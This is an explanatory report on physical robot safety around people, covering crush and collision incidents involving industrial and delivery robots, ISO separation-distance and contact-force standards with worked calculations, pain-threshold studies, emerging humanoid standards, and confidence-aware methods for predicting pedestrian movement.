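On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing centre in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a robotics company worker in his forties while he was checking its sensor. The robot normally lifted boxes of peppers onto a pallet. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, its gripper compressed his face and chest, and he died after being taken to hospital.

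News reports around the world repeated the claim that the robot mistook a man for a box. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, attributes the claim to police, who said the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. This may suggest that the software compared people with boxes and chose wrongly, but a local police official said in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* that the machine was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets.

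If a robot handled a man as it would a box, it may have had no category for people at all. A sensor that only registers whether something is at the pick-up point gives the same signal for a box and a man's chest. In that case, the evidence suggests that the machine failed to detect a person and made no prediction about his movement. Such a machine needs a way to detect people, or a barrier or switch that cuts its power when someone steps within reach. A power cutoff is difficult to use during inspection, since a technician may need the machine running to see whether its sensor works.

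The malfunction was only alleged in these early reports. Police were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed, according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023).

SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* also describes two earlier Korean accidents. In March 2023, a manufacturing robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car-parts factory in Gunsan, and in 2022 a robot beside a conveyor belt killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek. At least two of the three victims were inspecting the machine that crushed them. Journalists picked these three cases for their similarity, so the cases cannot show how often such accidents happen. But they involve a kind of encounter that navigation research in corridors and cafeterias leaves out, in which a person is deliberately close to the machine and may be in the one place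 where it is designed to handle only its load.

### A parking attendant behind a delivery robot

Starship Technologies makes small six-wheeled robots that deliver food and parcels along pavements. In 2023, one of them knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant in a garage at Arizona State University in Tempe. According to campus police, the robot crossed in front of her, she waited for it to pass and walked behind it, and it then reversed into her. The police report, quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, describes the robot as "abruptly changing direction".

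Accounts differ about what happened next. According to the police report cited in KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck injured by a food delivery robot* (2026), the robot struck her several times. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, the robot moved towards her again while she was on the ground. That account leaves open whether it touched her a second time.

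These accounts do not show how the robot's software represented her. The robot may not have detected her, for example because its sensors did not cover the space behind it well enough. It may have detected her while she stood waiting and predicted that she would stay there. Or the software may not have recognized that she started walking because the robot had gone past. An obstacle model cannot represent that connection, even with a perfect measurement of her position.

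If the robot did move towards her again after she fell, the cause was more likely a failure of detection or of control than of prediction, because it takes no sophisticated forecast to predict where a person lying on the ground will be. Software that recognises standing people may fail to recognise someone lying down, and a robot that does not detect a collision may resume its movement. Without the robot's data, both explanations are guesses.

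The attendant sued Starship in Maricopa County, alleging negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. She claims in the complaint that the robot backed into her, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), but no court has yet ruled on the claim. According to the police report quoted by 404 Media, a Starship employee asked for her details at the time so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

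KJZZ reports that Arizona law gives delivery robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians and requires their operators to carry liability insurance. A pedestrian who steps backwards into someone can usually feel the contact and stop. One of the first things this robot's records would need to show is whether it could do the same.

### Bus passengers in Tallinn

On 26 October 2026, at about 6 pm, a Starship robot making deliveries for Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia. The driver of an approaching bus braked sharply but could not avoid the robot. Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT), the city's bus company, says the robot's light was red, and that the bus driver and other road users confirmed this. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes video from inside the bus in which passengers fall to the floor or leave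 their seats. TLT reported that up to nine people were injured.

The number of people injured is uncertain because the figure of nine came from the bus company, TLT, which gave no details of the injuries. A TLT board member told ERR News (*Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*) that the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and continued the route when nobody said yes. A passenger later complained to TLT about their health. People can discover an injury hours after a fall, so the board member's account is compatible with the figure of nine.

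Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said in El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that the robot may have misread the signals because it was dark and an illuminated billboard stood behind them. From the robot's position, he added, the signals for pedestrians and for vehicles were in line with each other, and its light sensor had not worked properly. By his account, the software failed to detect a red light, not a person.

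Aaviksoo also said that the absence of vehicles approaching the robot may have influenced its decision to cross. This is hard to reconcile with the presence of the bus. Perhaps the software did not detect the bus, or predicted that it would turn off or stop, or the bus came into view only after the robot had set off. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and correcting how the robot reads signals would solve none of them.

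The robot did not touch the passengers, who fell because the driver reacted to it. Its planner would not ordinarily consider them, and a planner that counts only its own contact with people would record the crash as a collision with a vehicle and no injuries. To account for the danger, the software would have to predict that driving onto the crossing would make the driver brake and that people might be standing in the bus. It could also avoid the danger without these predictions by reliably waiting for a green light.

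TLT said that the robot left before police arrived. Starship agreed that it eventually left, but told ERR News that its staff had first moved it off the road to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes, and that they saw the bus leave and no emergency services at the scene. Starship also routed its robots around the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company gave its explanation of the misread signal before police had published any findings.

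An earlier collision in Tallinn hurt nobody but shows more about how these robots deal with other road users. In April 2020, a delivery robot was waiting on the pavement while a bus turned right. The bus driver told Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* that about a third of the bus had passed when the robot set off and drove into it. The newspaper also advised drivers that there was no point in giving way to delivery robots, because a robot would take a long time to treat the waiting car as a stationary object and start moving.

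If that description is right, the robot doesn't recognise that a driver has stopped on purpose to let it cross, and waits until the car looks parked. This is a clear everyday sign of software that ignores why people move as they do, though here the only harm is that the driver has to wait. The evidence is a newspaper's description of how the robots behaved in 2020, and Starship's software may have changed since.

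### What the totals leave out

Accident totals seldom include enough detail to identify any of these faults. The Asia Business Daily reports that about 95% of robot injuries occur in manufacturing, but this mainly shows where people work near powerful robots. The figure does not measure risk per hour of work, and it combines workers crushed by arms with no sensors and workers whose movements a sophisticated planner mispredicted.

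Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving autonomously. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. The other drivers may have been careless, but the Uber cars may also have braked when nobody behind expected it. In that case, the software would share some responsibility for ignoring how other drivers react. The totals alone can't separate these explanations. An investigator would also need to know why each Uber car was slowing down and whether an ordinary driver would have done the same.

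For delivery robots, both the number of injuries and the amount of driving are uncertain. In the week of the Tallinn crash, Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that its database showed no casualties from accidents involving delivery robots, but that some accidents may not have been reported to the police. The Arizona injury happened in 2023 and became more widely known when 404 Media obtained the police report in 2024, and the lawsuit followed two years later. Minor injuries that don't lead to legal action may leave no public record.

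Recorded injuries can be compared with Starship's totals, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) reports as 11 million autonomous deliveries and 24 million kilometres in seven countries. Aaviksoo added that robots had crossed the Tallinn junction successfully more than 4,000 times.

One crash in about 4,000 crossings is too little data for a reliable crash rate. If crashes at the junction happened independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 700 crossings to one in 160,000. Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because people looked up the figure for this junction only after a crash had happened there. The 4,000 crossings also include both day and night, although Starship's explanation depends on darkness and a lit billboard. A crossing on red while the road happened to be empty may well be included in the total as a success.

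Injury rates per kilometre have a similar weakness, because most of a delivery route may be empty pavement where no software could injure anyone. Dividing injuries by the number of times a robot came within a couple of metres of someone would be more useful for comparing robots' models of people. Injury figures also leave out robots that block the pavement without hurting anyone.

### What a useful record would contain

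NTSB investigators could identify the wrong prediction in the Tempe crash because Uber gave them the data behind the car's forecasts. No video of the crash could have shown that data.

For the Arizona garage, the raw sensor data would show whether the robot had detected the attendant before it reversed. If it had, the stored forecasts would show where the software predicted she would be. The record would also need to include the alternatives the planner considered, why it chose to reverse, any contact the robot registered, and whether a person was controlling it, since Starship's staff can take over a robot remotely. Aaviksoo told ERR News that staff do not watch the robots constantly because monitoring several thousand of them that way would be neither possible nor economical.

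Reporting duties after an accident tend to focus on immediate safety and help for the injured. An official at Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that a robot's operator must make sure that it stops and poses no further danger. The operator must also notify the emergency services if they can recognise, for instance through a camera, that someone is hurt. These duties do not preserve the robot's forecast of what people would do. In Tallinn, the duty to notify would also depend on whether a remote worker could tell from a robot's cameras that people had fallen inside a bus.

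After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that US regulators require companies testing automated cars to submit safety self-assessments, and that the regulators evaluate them. This requirement could reveal, before anyone is killed, that a design doesn't account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. It would not, by itself, provide the data needed to explain a later crash. A lawsuit might, and the one in Arizona could bring out Starship's records if it gets that far. US law bars the use of the NTSB's own reports as evidence in suits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate with its investigators.

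Injury logs can show that a robot's software failed to detect someone or predicted the wrong path, but even better logs could not show how the person would have reacted if the robot had moved differently. In Tempe, nobody knows whether the woman would have stopped, hurried or kept the same pace if the car had visibly slowed four seconds earlier. Learning how people react requires comparing encounters in which the robot's movement varies, and most of those end with nobody hurt. A duty to report only injuries would leave out nearly all of them, including the thousands of ordinary crossings at the junction in Tallinn.

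## How do safety standards protect people without predicting their intentions?

Standards for industrial robots assume that anyone nearby could walk straight at the robot at any moment, so they do not require it to predict what a worker will do next. The robot must either stop before the person could reach it or move gently enough that contact does little harm. This is a pessimistic obstacle model because it assumes the worker never slows down or steps aside.

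### From fences to shared workspaces

A fence is the simplest way to apply this assumption. It protects careful and distracted workers equally well, and an inspector can check it by looking. A light curtain uses beams of light instead and stops the robot when something crosses them. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) also describes scanners that monitor two zones around a robot. Anything above a minimum size slows the robot by entering the outer zone and stops it by entering the inner one.

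Manufacturers then began to sell lighter arms, often called cobots, for work beside people without a fence. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with four methods for sharing a workspace. The robot can stand still while a person is in the shared area, or the person can guide it by hand. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits.

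Barriers do not help a technician who has to stand beside a live machine, as the man killed in Goseong did. For such work, the standards provide separate operating modes, which protect the technician only if someone chooses the right one. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, describes a selector that workers can lock in position, with a manual mode in which the robot moves at reduced speed.

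### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding cell. New editions of both parts replaced those of 2011. In Part 2, ISO (2025) included most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now count as collaborative, because the danger from the same arm depends partly on whether it is carrying a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt.

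The new edition gives the two methods for moving near people different status. Annex L, on separation distances, is normative, so an application that uses the method has to follow it. Annex M, on contact limits, is informative, meaning that it offers guidance. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that Annex M repeats the limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, ISO/TS 15066 is expected to continue separately and eventually become a standard of its own.

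Part 1 now divides robots into two classes with different requirements and specifies a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. Both parts add cybersecurity requirements. According to Machine Design, Part 1 also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. A safety function is a part of the control system that people rely on for protection, such as a monitored speed limit, and the manufacturer must show that it is reliable enough for that role.

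### Speed and separation monitoring

The method compares the distance between the person and the robot with a protective separation distance, S_p. If the person is closer than S_p, the robot has to stop. The formula adds up everything that could close the gap before the robot is stationary:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop.

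| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
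| S_p | Total | 1.19 m |

More than half of the protective separation distance, S_p, comes from the person's own walking, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach. Halving the braking time would cut S_p by about 0.32 m, and 0.24 m of that is distance the person would have walked in the time saved.

The figure of 1.6 m/s is a convention that designers use when their sensors do not measure the person's speed. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces it to ISO 13855, a general machinery standard. In that paper's system, the controller represents the operator as a "collision object", and a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s stops when someone comes within about 0.8 m of its base. Svarny and colleagues calculated a distance of 1.17 m for an arm that moves at up to 1 m/s and needs 0.43 seconds to stop. They set C to zero because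 nobody could enter their workspace undetected.

A robot can also use the formula in reverse and slow down gradually as someone approaches, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If the robot brakes at a steady rate a and takes a time T to react, its highest permitted speed towards the person is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − D)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, S is the current distance and D is the combined allowance for intrusion and errors. The arm in the example may move at 1.0 m/s when the worker is 1.19 m away and at 0.52 m/s when she is 0.8 m away. It must be stationary by the time she is 0.46 m away.

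### The case for a crude model

The formula applies whatever the worker's reason for approaching, whether she is fetching a dropped screwdriver or has forgotten that the robot is on. Uber's software in Tempe could not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The formula avoids that gap because it assumes that anyone might move towards the machine at any time.

Other people can also check the calculation. An engineer can measure an installed robot's reaction time and braking distance and repeat the sum, and errors are easy to find. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a worked example with a robot speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The resulting separation distance is only 0.236 m, before any allowance for the sensor. But a robot that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 250 mm, so the inputs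 are inconsistent. It would be far harder to find a comparable mistake in a neural network that predicts people's intentions.

Even a system that only locates people becomes difficult to check when its sensing is more complex. Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera and OpenPose, a neural network that finds joints and facial features in images. They discarded detections with confidence below 0.6, a threshold they chose by running the network on a scene with nobody in it. An empty scene can reveal false alarms, but not how often the network misses people. They say that their system has no safety rating and could misplace a body part hidden from the camera. Evidence for an agent model would have to cover all of this and how people react to the robot.

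Better sensing lets the robot interrupt its work less often. A system that measures only a person's distance from the robot's base has to add the arm's 0.8 m reach, so it stops the arm when someone is 1.97 m from the base. If the system also tracks the arm's position, it can use a stopping distance of 1.17 m from the moving parts, plus an allowance for the size of each body part. In a mock pick-and-place task, the fastest permitted arrangement slowed the arm when any tracked part of the upper body came close and stopped it only for the head. Svarny and colleagues achieved this without predicting what the operator would do. Some later systems compute the reachable set, which is all the positions a person or robot could occupy within a given time.

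These worst-case calculations cover only people who behave as assumed. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m while the arm in the example reacts and brakes, so she would reach it before it stopped. A quickly moving hand can also exceed the assumed 1.6 m/s. Even if the robot stops perfectly, a person can still run into it, and Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do about that.

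### How fast may a robot touch someone?

People kept 1.19 m away from a robot cannot hand it a part or work on the same object. Power and force limiting lets them work closer by restricting how hard the robot can hit. Its usual formula treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the part of the robot involved in the impact (m_R) and the part of the body it hits (m_H), and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the person's tissue.

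Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit in three steps. At first the robot moves at speed v and the person is still. The tissue compresses until the two masses move together, and conservation of momentum gives their common speed as m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by that moment is ½μv², where

μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

is called the reduced mass. The model assumes that all of this energy goes into the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal gives

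v = F/√(μk)

Consider a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg that bumps into someone's chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which are a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a limit of 140 N for lasting contact. For a brief impact the limit doubles to 280 N. The reduced mass is 10.9 kg, so

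v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s

At that speed the tissue absorbs about 1.6 joules and compresses by 11 mm. The same calculation gives different limits for other parts of the body.

| Body region | Brief force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit for a 15 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s |
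| Back and shoulders | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Pelvis | 360 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.69 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

A hand can take a faster impact because it is light and moves away with the robot. If the robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, it has to use the lowest speed. Svarny and colleagues interpret ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding a moving robot from touching the head at all, so no speed is given for the head here. A worker who bends down can bring her head to the height where the designer expected her chest.

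There is also a limit on pressure. Svarny and colleagues used 240 N per square centimetre for a brief impact on the chest and assumed a contact area of one square centimetre. This lowers the permitted speed of the 15 kg robot from 0.54 to 0.46 m/s. The force limit is stricter than the pressure limit only when the contact area is larger than about 1.2 square centimetres.

The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the load. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite work by Kirschner and colleagues showing that this estimate is wrong. They recommend using the reflected mass, which is the arm's effective mass at the point of contact and changes with its posture and direction of motion. If a robot assessed at 15 kg had a reflected mass of 25 kg, an impact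 at 0.54 m/s would reach about 330 N and exceed the limit.

### Clamping

The formula assumes that the person's body can recoil. A chest pinned against a wall cannot recoil, so the calculation must use the robot's whole moving mass. For the 15 kg robot, this lowers the speed limit for the first moment of contact from 0.54 to 0.46 m/s.

A second limit requires the force on the chest to drop to 140 N after the first half second. Whether it does depends less on the robot's original speed than on how hard its motors keep pushing and how soon it detects the contact, so a robot could pass the impact test and still crush someone slowly. Detecting contact through the motor currents helps limit this later force, but Thumm and colleagues note that it is too slow to reduce the first peak much.

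The doubled limit for brief contact may be far too strict for people who are free to move. In experiments that Thumm and colleagues review, free impacts caused serious skin injuries at 5 to 20 times the speed that clamping did. Their system checks whether the arm could trap someone and applies the stricter clamping limits only when it could.

Measurements on a real arm also suggest that the formula can set a lower speed limit than safety requires. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a calculated limit of 0.16 m/s for lasting contact at one position of a KUKA arm. Measured safe speeds at that position ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 m/s, depending on the padding and the type of stop.

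Other simple rules are too lenient. ISO 10218-2 also has a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed. Under the spring model, a mass of more than about 17 kg moving at 0.25 m/s would exert more than 280 N on a clamped hand.

### Where the pain limits come from

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based largely on when people start to feel pain, because researchers can ethically measure pain in volunteers but cannot injure them. At the University of Mainz, researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. Because these tests covered only slow pressure, the limits for impacts, which are twice as high, rest on separate evidence that tissue tolerates short loads better.

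Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested clamping and impacts on 112 people. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a rod into the skin at 1 mm per second, and the volunteer used a hand switch to release it when they felt slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, usually 0.05 m/s faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves beneath it.

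Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects them unequally. Behrens and colleagues also describe most limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary because they come from unverified data in earlier literature. The 2025 edition repeated those limits.

On the evidence of *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 protect people from injury considerably better than from pain. Three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at a force below the limit, so contact exactly at the limit would have hurt most of them. But the most force they could bear was above the limit, and very few had even minor bruises afterwards.

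Researchers need other methods to test for serious injury. Experiments on cadavers and animals often use loads that would kill a person, which makes them a poor guide to bruises from a cobot. Thumm and colleagues describe an alternative by Haddadin and colleagues, who use a robot's reflected mass to look up its permitted speed in a database of injuries. Thumm and colleagues also report collision tests by Kirschner and colleagues on tissue outside a living body, in which sharp and edged objects damaged clamped skin at loads within the ISO limits.

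### Tools, loads and falls

That last result matters because robots usually carry something. A screwdriver tip might touch the chest over a tenth of a square centimetre. Even if the pressure limit held for an area that small, the 15 kg robot could move at only about 5 cm/s, and the tests on edged objects suggest that the limit would be too high. A hot or corrosive load can injure someone without any significant force. Engineers have to cover the tool, keep the point away from people or go back to keeping the robot and people apart.

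The speed limit also depends on the weight of the load. With a 10 kg part in its gripper, the 15 kg robot has an effective mass of 25 kg and a speed limit of 0.45 m/s for contact with the chest. The formula does not apply if the robot drops the part on someone's foot, because gravity determines how fast the part falls.

Falls are a more basic omission. Behrens and colleagues strapped each volunteer's body part to a rigid frame, so the force measurements were accurate but nobody could lose their balance. The limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 N, about the weight of 14 kg. Someone pushed that hard at chest height has to step back or brace herself, and may fall if she can't do so quickly. For the 73-year-old parking attendant in Arizona, hitting the ground may have been more dangerous than the contact with the robot.

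### Mobile robots and the public

ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and its scope assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes service robots, medical uses and the dangers of mounting a robot arm on a mobile platform. It therefore covers few of the robots in museums, shops or streets.

Some mobile machines have separate standards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 covers service robots. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, and ANSI lists a third part, from 2026, on the duties of companies that use them. ISO also has a working draft of a standard for industrial mobile robots in places that exclude or restrict the public.

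Legal scope would limit the use of the separation formula in public places, and so would crowding. A circle with a radius of 1.19 m covers about 4.4 square metres. At 0.55 people per square metre, the density at which the stop-and-wait robot in the Caltech cafeteria began to struggle, it would contain 2.4 people on average. If they stood at random, it would be empty less than a tenth of the time. The robot could drive more slowly and need less room, but a crowd would still stop it often. A factory can mark out floor space for the robot and train the few people who work there, but it has to keep everyone else out.

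Contact limits also transfer poorly, because the volunteers at Mainz were healthy adults, and a toddler's head may be level with the bumper of a delivery robot. Both methods cover only what the robot itself might touch, so neither calculation would include the passengers who fell in the Tallinn bus.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Both methods treat a stationary robot as safe, or nearly so. An arm bolted to the floor stays in place when its brakes engage, but a humanoid on two legs needs power to stay upright.

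A hypothetical humanoid is 1.7 m tall and weighs 60 kg, with its mass spread evenly from head to foot. If it falls over without bending, it releases about 500 joules, and its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The limits calculated earlier for contact with the chest were 1.6 joules and 0.54 m/s. A person in the way would not absorb all of the energy, and a real robot might crumple as it fell, but these effects are far too small to close the gap. The robot could hit anyone within 1.7 m of its feet, even if it was standing still when the power failed.

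Designers could have the robot crouch or sit down before it cuts its power. The software that keeps it balanced would then be a safety function, and it would have to work during the fault that triggered the stop. Checking that software is much harder than checking that a brake holds.

According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards left out industrial mobile robots that balance actively. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It covers any industrial mobile robot that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether it has legs or wheels.

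By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft out for consultation, not yet a draft international standard. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade body A3, said the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. She expected publication around May 2028. The draft covers only the robot, and a second part will cover its installation and use.

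Even then, its scope will leave out many humanoids. The draft excludes robots in non-industrial settings and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would not cover a humanoid greeting customers in a shop or one that a remote worker steers through a warehouse.

Humanoid production is well ahead of the standard. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to exceed 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard in December 2026, but its reported measures address matters such as emotional dependence, privacy and accountability, and do not include protection from a falling robot.

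### The EU Machinery Regulation

A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets essential health and safety requirements and leaves most technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission has formally listed a standard under the regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements it covers.

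No such route exists yet for self-balancing robots. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project that began in January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. Until it is ready, a manufacturer must meet the legal requirements and justify its own way of doing so. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

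The regulation covers machines in shops and homes as well as factories. Manufacturers must consider the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause. Where relevant, the machine must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do. The ISO formulas for force and distance don't require a robot to signal which way it will turn.

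## Can a robot predict people and notice when its predictions fail?

A robot arm that follows the separation formula has to stop when a worker comes too close, even if she is clearly walking past it to the door. Software that predicted where she was going could let the arm keep working. But if she turned back for a tool, the software would have to detect the mismatch between her movements and its forecast early enough for the arm to stop.

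### A goal and some noise

Many forecasts start from a goal. The noisily rational model, which roboticists took from cognitive science, assumes that people usually choose actions that get them efficiently to where they want to be, but sometimes do something else. In situation x, it gives an action u the probability

P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

where the sum runs over every action u′ that the person could take. Q is the value of an action for reaching the goal, and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she almost always chooses the best action.

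Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use this model to fly a small drone around a walking person. Their Q for each step is minus the length of her whole trip if she takes that step and then walks straight to the goal. Suppose the shopper in the supermarket aisle is ten metres from the milk. Her trip is still ten metres long if she steps one metre forward, but about eleven if she steps one metre sideways. Only the difference between values affects the probabilities, so the forward step can have the value 0 and the sidestep −1.

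If these are her only two options, the probability that she sidesteps is e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.007, at β = 5 and 0.38 at β = 0.5. The planner can therefore send the robot close beside her at β = 5 but has to leave room at β = 0.5.

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot, so their model still treats the person as an obstacle, although one with a goal.

### One sidestep is enough

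Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence, because a person can behave sensibly and still not move as the model predicts. For example, a shopper might walk round spilt coffee that isn't on the robot's map. The researchers' software estimates β from her movements while the robot is running.

Suppose it starts with equal belief in β = 5 and β = 0.5, and she steps sideways once. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the probability that it gave to the sidestep, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

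0.5 × 0.007 / (0.5 × 0.007 + 0.5 × 0.38) ≈ 0.02

The probability of β = 5 is now 1.7%. The forecast therefore relies almost entirely on β = 0.5, and the predicted chance that her next step is also sideways rises from 19% to 37%. Confidence returns more slowly than it fell, because a forward step is only 1.6 times as likely at β = 5 as at β = 0.5. She has to take nine forward steps before the two values are equally probable again.

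The real software uses about ten values of β. After each update, it evens out the beliefs slightly so that older observations count for less. To predict further ahead, it repeats the calculation from every place she could have reached. The planner then rejects any point on the robot's path where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

Uber's software in Tempe had no comparable check. It kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not have measured such a mismatch over time.

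### Tests with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system and flew a simulated drone through each recording. They compared their method with two versions that kept β fixed, one at 0.05, for cautious flight, and the other at 10, for high confidence in the predictions.

In the first test, people walked straight to a goal on the software's list, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to reach their destination. Surprisingly, permanent caution did not keep the drone further away, possibly because its long detours kept it near the person for longer. In the third test, people walked to two listed goals and then back to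 the start, which was not on the list. The three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated β finished several seconds sooner.

These results support updating β over fixing it at either extreme. They don't show how updating β compares with fixing it at a well-chosen value in between, or with constant-velocity prediction, which needs no list of goals. The people were also recorded without a drone present, so the recordings don't capture how they would react to one.

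The same idea works with a neural network as the predictor. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a car with the right of way approaching an intersection at 21 m/s when another driver pulls out early. The network, Trajectron++, predicted that this driver would wait, partly because the cars around her stayed behind the line. With confidence updating, the car lost confidence in that prediction early enough to detect the possible collision 47.8 m before the stop line. Without it, the car detected the danger only 5.83 m before the line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. An ordinary car can brake at the roughly 4.6 m/s² needed to stop within 47.8 m, but not at the roughly 38 m/s² needed to stop within 5.83 m. These results come from a single scene.

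### Five people in a room

A robot has to make another set of forecasts for each extra person. Earlier confidence-aware methods took so long to make predictions that their real-world demonstrations used slow robots and no more than two people, according to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026).

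Lu and colleagues speed up the calculation by sampling. For each person, the software draws 8,192 combinations of a goal and a β from its current probability estimates, simulates a walker for each, and counts where the walkers end up. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once and can produce about 125 forecasts a second for one person. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over uncompiled code on an ordinary processor. Compiled code on the same ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds for the longest forecast, compared with 0.008 seconds on the graphics processor, so the hardware accounts for a factor of about 29.

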